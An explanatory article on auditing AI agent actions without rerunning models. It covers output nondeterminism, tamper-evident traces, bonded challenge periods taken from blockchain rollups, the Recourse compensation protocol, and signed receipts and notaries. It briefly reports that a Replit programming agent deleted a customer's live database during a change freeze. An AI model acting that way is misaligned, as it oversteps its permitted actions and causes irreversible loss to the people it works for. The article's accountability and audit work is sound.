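# Auditing AI agent actions without re-executing model inference

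## Why a contested agent action cannot simply be run again

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it and the tools it can call, such as a search function, a customer database or a payment service. Because the tools act on the world, people can dispute what an agent did, and somebody then has to determine whether the action was proper. Re-execution, the obvious method, works badly or not at all for most agents in commercial use. It involves running the model's computation again, in whole or in part, and comparing the results.

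People use several procedures to audit an agent's action without re-executing model inference, which is the computation that turns a model's input into its response. Some apply written rules to a protected record of the session. Others accept an action provisionally and give objectors a fixed time to dispute it, with money at stake. A few do repeat part of the computation, but only the small part in dispute. Some cases end with a human arbitrator.

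### What happens in an agent session

The provider is the party that operates an agent and answers for its actions, and the harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents run through much the same cycle. The harness builds an input from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds either with a message to the user, which ends the cycle, or with a request for a tool call. The model cannot carry out the call itself, so the harness does, then appends the result to the input and sends the longer input back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

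Even a full log kept by whoever runs the Codex harness does not capture the model's full input, which makes a session hard to repeat later. OpenAI's server adds its own system message to what the harness sends. The harness also cannot read everything it sends. It returns the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, and when a conversation grows too long, it replaces the conversation with a shorter list that contains another encrypted item.

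The ordered record of one session, with its model inputs and responses, tool calls, results and approvals, is the trace. Take an invented case, which will come up again in later sections. A shop pays a provider to run its refund agent. One session leaves a trace of 64 records, and four of them matter here:

| Record | Where it comes from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Order lookup (a tool) | "return window closed" |
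| 41 | Harness | Marks the case "eligible" |
| 42 | Model | Asks for a refund |
| 43 | Refund call (a tool) | Pays out $480 |

The shop owner notices the payment and contests it.

If the provider reran the session to settle the dispute, the order lookup would query a database that already shows the refund, and a live refund tool might pay another $480. The provider would have to feed in the stored tool results instead. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that stored results are not enough once the agent makes a call that is not among them. Whether that happens depends on how closely the model reproduces its original output.

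### Why the same input gives a different response

A model writes its response in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which removes this source of variation between runs.

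An auditor often cannot rerun a model at temperature zero. Suzuki's *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments in October 2026, covering seven models from three companies, each reached by two routes. Eight deployments rejected temperature zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it.

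Where the setting does work, the arithmetic still gets in the way. Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every step. The order of an addition can therefore change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The usual 64-bit floating-point format can represent only numbers spaced 16,384 apart near 10²⁰. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ therefore changes nothing, and subtracting 10²⁰ from the result leaves zero instead of 0.1. A single response from a large model requires billions of additions, usually in formats much less precise than 64-bit.

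This explains why two runs can differ, but not why the order would change from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes the change mostly to batching. It rejects the common explanation that thousands of processor cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, because a graphics processor (GPU) that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns exactly the same bits every time. With batching, a server handles many customers' requests together, and its programs split up their sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. One customer's response therefore depends on how busy the server was at that moment, which the customer can neither see nor restore.

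Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers installed routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Suzuki ran a similar test with another open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single server under load from eight senders. The output varied on 58 of 70 prompts with such routines switched off. Switching them on eliminated the variation and made the run take 18% longer.

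Changing the hardware can also change the result. When Suzuki moved a perfectly repeatable document-assessment system to a different GPU model, 30 of the 650 assessments with unchanged prompts produced a different verdict. Eleven days later, a second machine with the new GPU model exactly reproduced the results of the first machine with that model, so the difference lay between chip designs. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) accepts such differences on mixed hardware and requires only that results fall within numerical error bounds.

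An error in the last digits can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. It changes which token is chosen, and everything after that token continues from different words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs and batch sizes, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun is therefore likely to repeat a step to which the model gave a high probability, but contested actions are probably more often ones where the choice was close.

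Someone who controls the whole system can repeat a run exactly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what to record: the revision of the model and of its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the inference engine and its version, the routine that computes attention, the numerical precision, the state of the cache and the batching policy. A provider that runs an open model on its own machines can record all of this, but one that buys responses from a closed model over the internet sees very little of it.

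### How often reruns agree

How often a rerun matches the original depends heavily on which parts of the output are compared. Suzuki gave each of 14 deployments the same 70 prompts, five times on each of two days. Every prompt asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a requirement, and the model had to return a label, a reason and quoted evidence. Every deployment gave different outputs to repeated runs of at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. Within one day, Claude Opus 5.5, on Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 prompts and the passages it cited on 23, while GPT-6 Astra, on OpenAI's, changed its label on six. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept every label the same within each day but changed one or two between days, which a single-day test would have missed. Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic alternative, which is a reason to want someone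 else to repeat the measurement, but the finding that outputs vary is consistent with what is known about batching.

When a model is run again, its choice of answer is more likely to repeat than its exact output. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five models that return a choice between two answers along with a probability, sending each model 50 sets of questions twice. Four models made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. But for Jev 1.14, one of those four, the results were bit-for-bit identical only 36% of the time.

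When an agent's model gives a different response at one step, the input to every later step changes. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same call. The order of the tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments, which are the values the model fills in for each call, were less consistent, at 0.69. Final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases. Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure, since many were only in phrasing or date format. Such differences could matter more in a refund call, where one of the arguments is the amount.

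Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial cases. When handling faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three of its runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. One record contained a negative trade price. The agent decided to quarantine it in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. A rerun could not have reliably shown an auditor whether the agent had tried to alert anyone. On three other cases, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools but changed its decision. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents that start from identical states and then contradict each other.

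A rerun is therefore weak evidence in either direction. If the second run does not produce the refund request, the provider can attribute the difference to noise, often correctly. A repeated request shows only that it was a likely response. Additional runs strengthen the evidence slowly. Suzuki calculates that after five identical results in a row, the chance of a different result on any given run could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

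### Retired models and the price of a rerun

Rerunning an action also requires that the model still exist. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that requests to retired models fail, and in October 2025 Anthropic was promising customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI likewise stops accepting requests for a model through its standard service after the shutdown date. A table quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, gives the August 2025 version of GPT-5 a lifetime of sixteen months, ending on December 11, 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 was due to leave Anthropic's service on June 15, 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation platform Make to its users. Yagubyan and Khatchadourian had both used that model, so nobody can repeat their runs there any more. European rules oblige makers of medical devices to keep their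 technical documentation for at least ten years, much longer than these models' lifetimes. Companies with closed models do not hand out the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so an outsider cannot keep a private copy for later disputes.

Cost is the weakest objection to rerunning a single session but the strongest to rerunning sessions in bulk. Rerunning one refund session costs little compared with $480. But an agent's input grows with every step, a long session contains hundreds of model calls, and a meaningful comparison needs several runs. A provider that had to rerun every action this way would multiply its largest computing expense. Yao and colleagues raise the same objection to schemes in which several parties run every computation and accept the majority's result.

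### Three questions in one dispute

Suppose that all these obstacles vanished and the model could be rerun perfectly. The shop owner's complaint would still be mostly unanswered, because a dispute over an agent's action can raise three different questions:

1. Which model produced this response?
2. Did the recorded steps happen, and did they follow from one another?
3. Was the action allowed?

Re-execution helps check which model a provider ran. Customers have good reason to check, since a provider can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. The text doesn't have to match exactly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that when the provider and the checker use the same random seed (the starting value for the random choices), over 98% of tokens match, which is enough to expose many substitutions statistically. Other kinds of evidence, such as a fingerprint of the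 model's internal values for a given text, can mislead. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could write the text by hand and compute a flawless fingerprint afterwards.

Suppose the check on record 42 confirms that the agreed model received an input marking the case "eligible" and responded normally by requesting a refund. The error is in the previous record, where ordinary software changed "return window closed" to "eligible". No test of the model will find that error, but a check on whether each step follows from the previous ones would.

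Even a perfect answer about the model leaves open whether the refund was allowed. The shop may let a manager waive the return window, and record 12 may hold the manager's approval. In that case the refund was proper, and record 41 looks odd only to someone who has not seen the waiver. A provider could also breach its contract by swapping in a cheaper model, and that model could still issue a refund that the shop's rules allow.

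In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) divide the questions slightly differently, into what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Checking a record against a policy rule can give "comply", "violate" or undecidable. If the harness never records managers' approvals, nobody can tell from the trace whether a waiver existed, and more records of other kinds will not help.

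### Hashes, signatures and bonds

Procedures that avoid re-execution share a few tools, most of them from cryptography. One is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from data of any length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. The program hashes each of the 64 records of the refund session, then hashes the results in pairs to get 32, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that record 41 belongs to the trace, the provider shows that record and six hashes, and anyone can recompute the root from them without seeing the other 63 records.

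A commitment is a published hash, often such a root, that fixes data without revealing it, so that others can detect later changes. If the data is easy to guess, such as a field that can only read "eligible" or "not eligible", the provider has to mix in random characters before hashing. Otherwise, outsiders could hash both values and see which one matches. In Yao and colleagues' system, one commitment ties together the model's weights and structure, the input and the output.

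A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from some data and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly this data, but not that the data is true. If the provider signs a trace in which "eligible" is a mistake, the signature is still valid.

A bond is money that someone deposits in advance and loses if found to be in the wrong. When a customer or a rival disputes a result under the rules of Yao and colleagues, the system freezes the bond of whoever ran the model until the dispute ends.

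## How challenge periods work

A challenge period is a fixed time in which anyone entitled to object can dispute the provider's claim about an agent's action. The claim is accepted provisionally, and it is checked closely only if someone objects. Most actions are never disputed, so closely checking all of them would mostly waste effort.

### The life of a claim

In the refund case, the procedure could run as follows, with invented amounts and deadlines:

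1. Before the agent starts work, the provider deposits a $5,000 bond with a party that neither side controls.
2. The agent runs its session and pays out the $480.
3. The provider publishes a commitment to the 64 records, together with a claim that the refund followed the shop's rules.
4. The challenge period begins. It lasts three days.
5. If nobody objects in time, the claim becomes final, and the part of the bond that backed it is free to back another action.
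6. If the shop owner objects, the owner becomes the challenger and deposits a bond too, say $50. The provider hands over the disputed records. An adjudicator, which may be a program, a person or a committee, compares them with the commitment and decides whether the claim was true.
7. If the claim was false, the owner gets $480 from the provider's bond and the $50 back. If it was true, the provider keeps its bond and receives the $50.

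The challenger's bond discourages people from objecting to everything in the hope of an easy win. The provider also needs a deadline, because otherwise it could avoid losing by never producing the records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes that a provider lose if it has not sent its evidence within three days.

A claim can become final even if it is false. For example, if the harness wrongly marks a case "eligible" and nobody looks at the refund within three days, that claim becomes final.

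### From rollups to agents

In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) trace the procedure to Truebit, a protocol for verifying computations done by someone else. Optimistic rollups then used it at large scale. A rollup takes work off a blockchain such as Ethereum by executing batches of transactions elsewhere and reporting only the outcome. With an optimistic rollup, Ethereum accepts the reported outcome unless someone proves an error.

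The report goes to a smart contract, a blockchain program that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. As *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) describes, whoever reports the outcome puts up a bond, and anyone who disagrees can post a counterclaim. The two sides then make a series of moves until the contract can determine which side is right. In February 2025, the three leading optimistic rollups secured more than $30 billion this way.

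A waiting period is of limited use without a method for deciding who is right. The rollup Optimism at first had no such method. It relied on a seven-day window in which a committee could change the software if someone detected fraud, according to Blockworks' *Optimism’s permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia*. Users could not challenge invalid withdrawals themselves until June 2024, as The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024) reported.

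A rollup's claim has one right answer, which anyone can recompute from the public transactions. Claims about agents are harder to check because rerunning the model settles little, so the claim has to be about something with a definite answer, such as whether a refund exceeded a limit. In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) accept this restriction in their design for a blockchain on which agents hire and pay one another. A challenger can prove that the system broke its own payment rules, but not that a language model gave a bad answer.

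The evidence is usually private. A trace can contain customers' names and orders, so the provider publishes only a hash of it, and the challenger has to get the records from the provider they are challenging. A rollup can reject a false claim before any money leaves, but a refund issued by an agent has already been paid when the dispute starts.

### What sets the length

The challenge period has to give a challenger time to notice a problem, fetch the evidence and file an objection. For a program that monitors AGNT2, Ruan and Zhang estimate one to five minutes to fetch the data, under a minute to recompute the result, under a minute to prepare a proof and under five minutes to get it onto the blockchain. The total is 8 to 12 minutes at worst, so they set the period at one hour. That is enough only for errors that a program can find without human help, since a shop owner who reviews refunds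 once a month would find an error too late to challenge it.

Rollups also have programs that look for errors, yet they wait for days. According to *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* by L2BEAT, a website that monitors and rates rollups, the wait is mainly a safeguard against someone keeping the challenger's objection off Ethereum until time runs out, and it is a misconception that the number of moves in a dispute sets the length. A group that controlled most of the computers that confirm Ethereum's transactions could block the objection until everyone else switched to a version of the network without them. L2BEAT allows six days for that and one for the dispute itself, for the traditional total of seven. Its *Stage 1 update* later lowered the minimum to five days for rollups that are not yet fully decentralized. The update disregards majority attacks on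 Ethereum and allows one day for overcoming bribery and four for network failures.

Bribery means paying whoever assembles each block of transactions to leave the objection out. Suppose the challenger has to get *N* transactions into any of the next *T* blocks and can spend *D* on fees. Berger and colleagues prove that an attacker can be sure of preventing this only with a budget of at least

(*T* − *N* + 1) / *N* × *D*.

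A challenger with a budget of *D* who needs *N* transactions included can offer *D*/*N* for each, and an attacker has to match that offer in all but *N* − 1 of the blocks in the challenge period. Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day, so keeping out a single transaction for one day costs the attacker 7,200 times the challenger's budget. About $14 million in fees would therefore be enough against an attacker with $100 billion. Doubling the period roughly doubles what the attacker needs. An agent's provider can block objections much more cheaply if it runs the complaints channel itself.

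A longer period also ties up money for longer. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes liquidity providers as a way for rollup users to avoid the delay. They pay out a withdrawal at once and wait in the user's place. When Base (2026), Coinbase's rollup, announced a cut in its usual delay from seven days to five, it gave these firms' locked capital as one reason. Base could shorten the delay because each claim now needs a proof from the start, whereas previously a claim was accepted if nobody objected. The remaining wait leaves time to detect and disable a faulty prover. According to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*, the delay is one day when two different kinds of proof agree.

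A challenge period ties up the bond posted by an agent's provider. Suppose an agent issues 200 refunds a day of up to $500 each. If the bond had to cover every refund still open to dispute, a seven-day period would require $700,000 and a four-hour period about $17,000.

The periods in use or proposed in late 2026 range from an hour to a week:

| System | What waits | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AGNT2 (a design) | Claims about the shared ledger | 1 hour |
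| AGNT2 (a design) | Disputes over a payment channel between two agents | 4 hours |
| Base | Withdrawals with two proofs | 1 day |
| Base | Withdrawals with one proof | 5 days |
| OP Mainnet | Claims about the rollup's state | at least 3.5 days |
| Arbitrum One | Claims about the rollup's state | 6.4 days |
| OP Mainnet | Withdrawals | 7 days |

Base's shorter delay took effect in mid-2026, after a postponement reported in The Block's *Base delays Beryl hard fork over B20 registry timing issue*. The figures for OP Mainnet, Optimism's rollup, come from L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*. Arbitrum One's period is 6.4 days because Arbitrum counts time in blocks. Its *Customizable challenge period* gives the default as 45,818 Ethereum blocks, "approximately one week", but Ethereum's blocks have become slightly faster since that number was set. A dispute on Arbitrum One can add at most one more period, according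 to Arbitrum, while extensions on OP Mainnet can add up to ten days in an extreme case.

### Delaying the action or only the settlement

Transactions inside a rollup take effect within seconds. Only withdrawals to Ethereum are delayed, and the money does not move until the challenge period ends. A provider could similarly hold each refund for a day before paying it. The shop owner could then stop a wrong refund instead of seeking compensation for it.

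Most of an agent's actions cannot wait for a challenge period to end, because the next step needs the result of the last one. A session with 100 tool calls that each waited an hour would take more than four days. The provider can instead let the agent act immediately and delay only the settlement of claims about what it did, so the length of the period doesn't affect the agent's speed. However, the customer bears any loss until the claim is settled, and the bond has to be large enough to cover it.

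### How Recourse sorts actions and claims

In July 2025 a programming agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive promised a refund, but Hua and colleagues point out that he did so only out of goodwill. Recourse, a protocol that Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026, would make such compensation an obligation backed by funds. The protocol delays only settlement, so the agent keeps working while earlier claims are open.

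Before an action runs, Recourse puts it in one of three classes:

- Reversible actions have a reliable undo, such as a change to a file with a version history. The software rolls them back if they go wrong.
- Compensable actions can do damage, but the damage stays within known limits, agreed evidence can measure it, and a bond can pay for it. Deleting too many database rows is compensable if a snapshot (a saved copy) exists.
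- Excluded actions include data leaks, irreversible transfers and effects on the physical world. They need a hard block or a person's approval beforehand.

For a compensable action, the provider registers a contract that names the action, the resources it may touch, the recovery procedure, the losses covered, the payout formula, the bond, the required evidence and the deadlines. The software lets the action run only if the bond is large enough:

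bond ≥ open exposure + maximum payout of the new action.

Open exposure is the amount the provider may still have to pay for earlier actions. In the sample contract for database changes, the maximum payout is $1,000 per action and the bond is $10,000. If open exposure is $9,000, one more action can run. That raises exposure to $10,000, so the next action has to wait until a claim closes or the provider adds money to the bond.

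When an action goes wrong, recovery comes first, and the bond pays only for the damage that remains. This order also produces better evidence, because a record of the restored data shows what is still missing, while a payout before recovery would have to rest on an estimate. The software then tests whether the claim can be settled objectively, meaning that the contract and the receipts alone determine the payout. A receipt is a signed record of one action, and here the recovery gets one too. For a deletion that went too far, the tests are:

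| Condition | Check in the database case | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Within scope | The deletion affected only the part of the database named in the contract | Exclusion |
| Covered loss | The lost rows fall under the covered losses, and no data leaked | Exclusion |
| Sound evidence | The company that hosts the database has signed the receipt | Arbitration |
| Recovery | Proof of the restoration arrived by the deadline | Arbitration |
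| Computable payout | The row count and the downtime are in the agreed format | Arbitration |
| Collateral | The locked bond covers the maximum payout | Arbitration |

If every test succeeds, the customer states the amount owed and deposits a bond. The smart contract pays automatically unless someone disputes the amount within the challenge period. An arbitrator can award money from the bond only for covered losses and only up to the cap.

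Suppose an agent that should delete old test accounts deletes 5,000 rows too many. Restoring the latest snapshot brings back all but 120 rows, which were newer than the snapshot, and the database is down for 30 minutes. The sample contract's formula combines lost rows and downtime. At invented rates of $5 a row and $4 a minute, it gives

120 × $5 + 30 × $4 = $720.

The customer claims $720, and if nobody objects, the contract pays. If the only signature on the receipt came from the provider's software, the claim would go to an arbitrator. If the agent had also sent the rows to an outsider, the claim would be excluded. Bindschaedler and colleagues had two people label ten test cases, and the labels differed on two, including the case of a loss above $1,000. The protocol's rules exclude such a loss.

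In the refund example the provider made the claim, so the provider benefited if nobody objected. In Recourse the customer makes the claim, and the provider or an outside observer has to object if the amount is too high. Customers therefore don't have to watch the provider's claims, but their own exaggerated claims succeed when nobody checks them.

### What the tests of Recourse found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on a simulated database workload with deliberately injected failures. Compared with permission checks plus local recovery, it cut uncompensated harm by 49.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±12.6 percentage points over ten random seeds. One set of runs shows where the reduction comes from, with harm measured in units of one deleted row:

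| System | Harm done | Restored | Paid for | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks only | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission checks and local recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Centralized escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units, but payments account for only 1,198 of them. The other 1,332 units of harm never happened because Recourse let fewer actions run. A stricter permission check might have prevented that harm without any bond.

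Centralized escrow, in which one platform holds the deposit, did exactly as well because it used the same payout rule. The blockchain adds protection against the platform. Neither side controls the deposit, outsiders can file disputes, the contract pays even if the provider refuses to cooperate, and the record of past claims remains available if the provider shuts down. These protections are useful to companies that don't trust each other, but a shop and a provider that both trust an independent escrow agent need them much less.

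At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume for Base, registering a contract, posting the bond and settling one undisputed claim would cost $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 cap. The same steps would cost about six cents at the far lower fees they measured on Base's test network.

Losses were largest when claims were exaggerated and nobody challenged them, rising to about five times the normal level. In a test with colluding challengers, the false-rejection rate was 58%. The bond of ten times the cap was enough for bursts of up to eight failures but not for sixteen. Large bursts matter because one faulty update can make an agent fail in many sessions at once.

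The program sorted claims as expected in all ten tests, nine with an injected fault and one control without. But the same researchers wrote the rules, the program and the expected answers, so this shows only that the program follows its specification. The system for collecting evidence is less developed. The researchers also ran Recourse on local copies of a database, a code repository and a cloud service, where it refused 19 of 60 actions as out of scope. Only the provider's own software signed the receipts, so under Recourse's rules every resulting claim goes to arbitration. Automatic payment for damage to a real company's database would require the host's signature, which the current software cannot obtain.

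### Harm that a verdict cannot undo

A verdict can transfer money, but it cannot undo the leak of a customer list. The harm from a leak is also hard to estimate in advance, so there is no sensible size for the bond. Recourse therefore excludes leaks, whatever cap the contract sets. It also excludes irreversible transfers, such as blockchain payments. Algithami (2026) stresses in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that nobody can reverse these payments once the network has finalized them. An agent that can sign transactions can send one before any person can intervene.

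The exclusion seems too broad for payments. The $480 refund is compensable if the shop can recover it from the customer's card, but Recourse excludes it if the shop can't, even though the loss is exactly $480 and a bond could easily cover it.

A shop can guard against wrong refunds by holding large ones for a day, so that the challenge period comes before the payment. Leaks are harder to prevent this way, because an agent can reveal a customer's details in the wording of an ordinary web search, and an agent that had to wait a day for every search would be of little use.

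## Keeping a record that nobody can change afterwards

Resolving a dispute over an agent's action usually depends on the trace, which the provider usually stores on its own computers. The provider therefore has a reason and an opportunity to edit it. A provider can always change a file on its own machine, but several techniques make the change detectable. A record protected this way is called tamper-evident.

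### Chains and checkpoints

The basic technique is a hash chain, in which the hash of each record also covers the hash of the one before. The latest hash therefore depends on everything recorded so far. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, compute the hash of record *k* as

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ)).

Here H is the hash function, *s*ₖ the record's number, *t*ₖ its type, *c*ₖ its content, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Because the formula hashes the content separately, a provider can show that record 40 belongs to the chain while revealing only hashes of the other records' contents.

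A chain that never leaves the provider's computers protects very little, since the provider can change one record and quickly recompute all the later hashes. Some of the hashes have to go to other people while the session is still running. In the insurance scheme of Hua and colleagues, recording software in the harness produces a checkpoint after every record, signs it and sends it to the user. The checkpoint contains the session's identifier, the number of records so far and a hash that covers them all. For users who don't keep their checkpoints, the software also publishes some on a blockchain, for example after every ten new records or 30 seconds, and it publishes a hash of the complete trace at the end. Because checkpoints include the record count, the provider can't later pass off a trace that stops at record 42 as complete if the shop owner holds a checkpoint for 64 records.

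In the refund case, a dishonest provider could hide the harness's error by changing record 40 from "return window closed" to "return window open". Suppose the harness publishes a hash after every 16 records and sends no other checkpoints. An auditor recomputes the hashes from the trace that the provider hands over and compares them with the published ones:

| When the provider changes record 40 | Hash of records 1–32 | Hash of records 1–48 | Hash of records 1–64 |
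|---|---|---|---|
| After the session | Matches | Differs | Differs |
| Between records 48 and 64 | Matches | Differs | Matches |
| Before record 48 | Matches | Matches | Matches |

In the first two cases, the auditor knows that someone changed the trace and that the earliest change lies between records 33 and 48. In the last case, someone altered the text before the harness computed the hash, so every check succeeds. Later model inputs repeat the lookup result, but the provider can change those copies too.

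A signed checkpoint after every record shortens this gap to almost nothing.

### What PeerReview could prove

Haeberlen and colleagues designed PeerReview for networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another, and tested it on a file system, an email system and a system for distributing data to many receivers. Every machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. The sender attaches a signed hash of its log entry to each message, and the receiver replies with a signed hash of its own entry. Each side then has evidence that the other logged the message. Neither can invent an incoming message, because logging one requires the sender's signature.

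A machine could still keep two logs. Suppose a server with 10 units of storage promises 8 to one client and 5 to another, and shows each client a log without the other's request. Both logs look correct. PeerReview therefore assigns several other machines to each server as witnesses, and the clients forward the server's signed hashes to them. The witnesses ask the server for one continuous stretch of log containing all these hashes, which it can't produce. An agent's provider could do the same by signing one checkpoint for the shop owner and publishing a different one. In Hua and colleagues' scheme, this fails if the owner files the signed checkpoint, because the verifier compares the trace with both checkpoints.

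The witnesses also run the log through a clean copy of the server's software and compare the results. If they differ, the log and the signed hash prove to anyone that the server is faulty, and PeerReview classes it as "exposed". A server that doesn't answer is only "suspected", because it may be slow or disconnected, and it can clear itself by answering. A correct machine is never exposed. If at least one witness is honest and a faulty machine's behavior affects a correct one, the witnesses eventually expose the faulty machine or one of its accomplices, or suspect one of them permanently.

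These proofs require software that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model doesn't meet that requirement, although a harness may if the auditor feeds it the stored model responses. PeerReview also can't verify whether information from outside the network is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log would be in perfect order, and only other stations or a satellite image could reveal the error.

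### Who signs the receipt

A receipt covers a single action and can be very short. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a format with six fields: an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the result, the time and a signature. Receipts in Recourse, the compensation protocol of Bindschaedler and colleagues, also contain hashes of the affected resource before and after the action.

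How much a receipt is worth depends mostly on who signed it. Recourse distinguishes four levels:

| Level | Who vouches for the action | Who can check | How a claim is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Anyone, by repeating the action on public data | Anyone | Automatically, unless someone objects |
| L1 | The company that runs the database or other infrastructure | Anyone with that company's public key | Automatically, unless someone objects |
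| L2 | The adapter, the provider's software that connects the agent to the tool | Someone with a key known to the provider | By an arbitrator |
| L3 | The person making the claim | Whoever reviews the dispute | By the contract's default rule |

For the $480 refund, a signed confirmation from the card company would be L1 evidence, an entry signed by the provider's harness would be L2, and the shop owner's own account of what happened would be L3. L0 evidence would exist only if the payment had gone over a public blockchain.

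An L2 receipt is only as trustworthy as the provider that holds the key. To reach L1, Recourse would need evidence its adapters can't forge, such as a cloud company's signed audit log. L0 is even harder to reach for a private database, because the owner would have to publish commitments to the database's state in a public log.

Many receipt schemes stay under the provider's control, including several that *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares. In Agent Receipts, an open specification, the agent itself signs. In a product from Attested Intelligence, the agent holds no keys and a relay between the agent and its tools signs, but the relay belongs to whoever operates the agent. Such a signature can stop a provider from disowning an action later, but it is much less useful to a customer who suspects that the provider made up the entry. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving the request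 should sign instead.

### Notarized sessions and trusted proxies

A service has to cooperate for its responses to be signed, and a small provider is unlikely to get that cooperation from a large AI company. An ordinary encrypted web connection assures the provider that a response came from the real server, but the provider can't prove this to anyone else. Both ends of the connection share the same secret keys, so the provider could have written the response itself.

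Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, tested two ways around this for models reached over the internet. One uses a notary, an independent computer that takes part in the connection:

1. The provider's computer and the notary open the encrypted connection together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The provider sends the request and receives the response. The notary can't read either, and doesn't learn which server is at the other end.
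3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange.
4. In a dispute, the provider reveals the relevant parts and keeps the rest hidden, such as the password for its account with the AI company. The auditor checks the revealed parts against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

The other way is to use a trusted proxy, a relay that forwards the request and signs a record of what passed through. It runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The proxy is faster, but it handles everything unencrypted, so a breach of that environment would expose passwords and private instructions.

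Grigor and colleagues measured both with requests of 500 bytes and responses of about a kilobyte. Times are in seconds per message:

| Model | Direct | Trusted proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
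| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The proxy added at most 18% to the time a call took. The notary added between 16% and 77% for the first message, and by the 32nd message, a call took two to eight times as long as a direct one. The delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation, and a larger exchange takes longer to set up with the notary. Grigor and colleagues' own notaries could handle 64 kilobytes in each direction, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English text, which many agent sessions exceed.

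Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that uses both methods. It fetches public market prices through a proxy and asks the model for trading decisions through a notary, because those requests contain secrets. A decision took 5.8 seconds with the notary and 4.2 seconds with a proxy. This difference hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

In the refund case, notarizing the order lookup would close the gap before the checkpoint. The provider could still change "closed" to "open" in its trace, but it wouldn't have a notary's signature for the new text. However, it could still omit exchanges it didn't like. Since a model's responses vary, the provider could ask the same question five times, have all five responses notarized and show only the most convenient one. It could also present an old exchange as a recent one, because the proofs don't protect against reuse.

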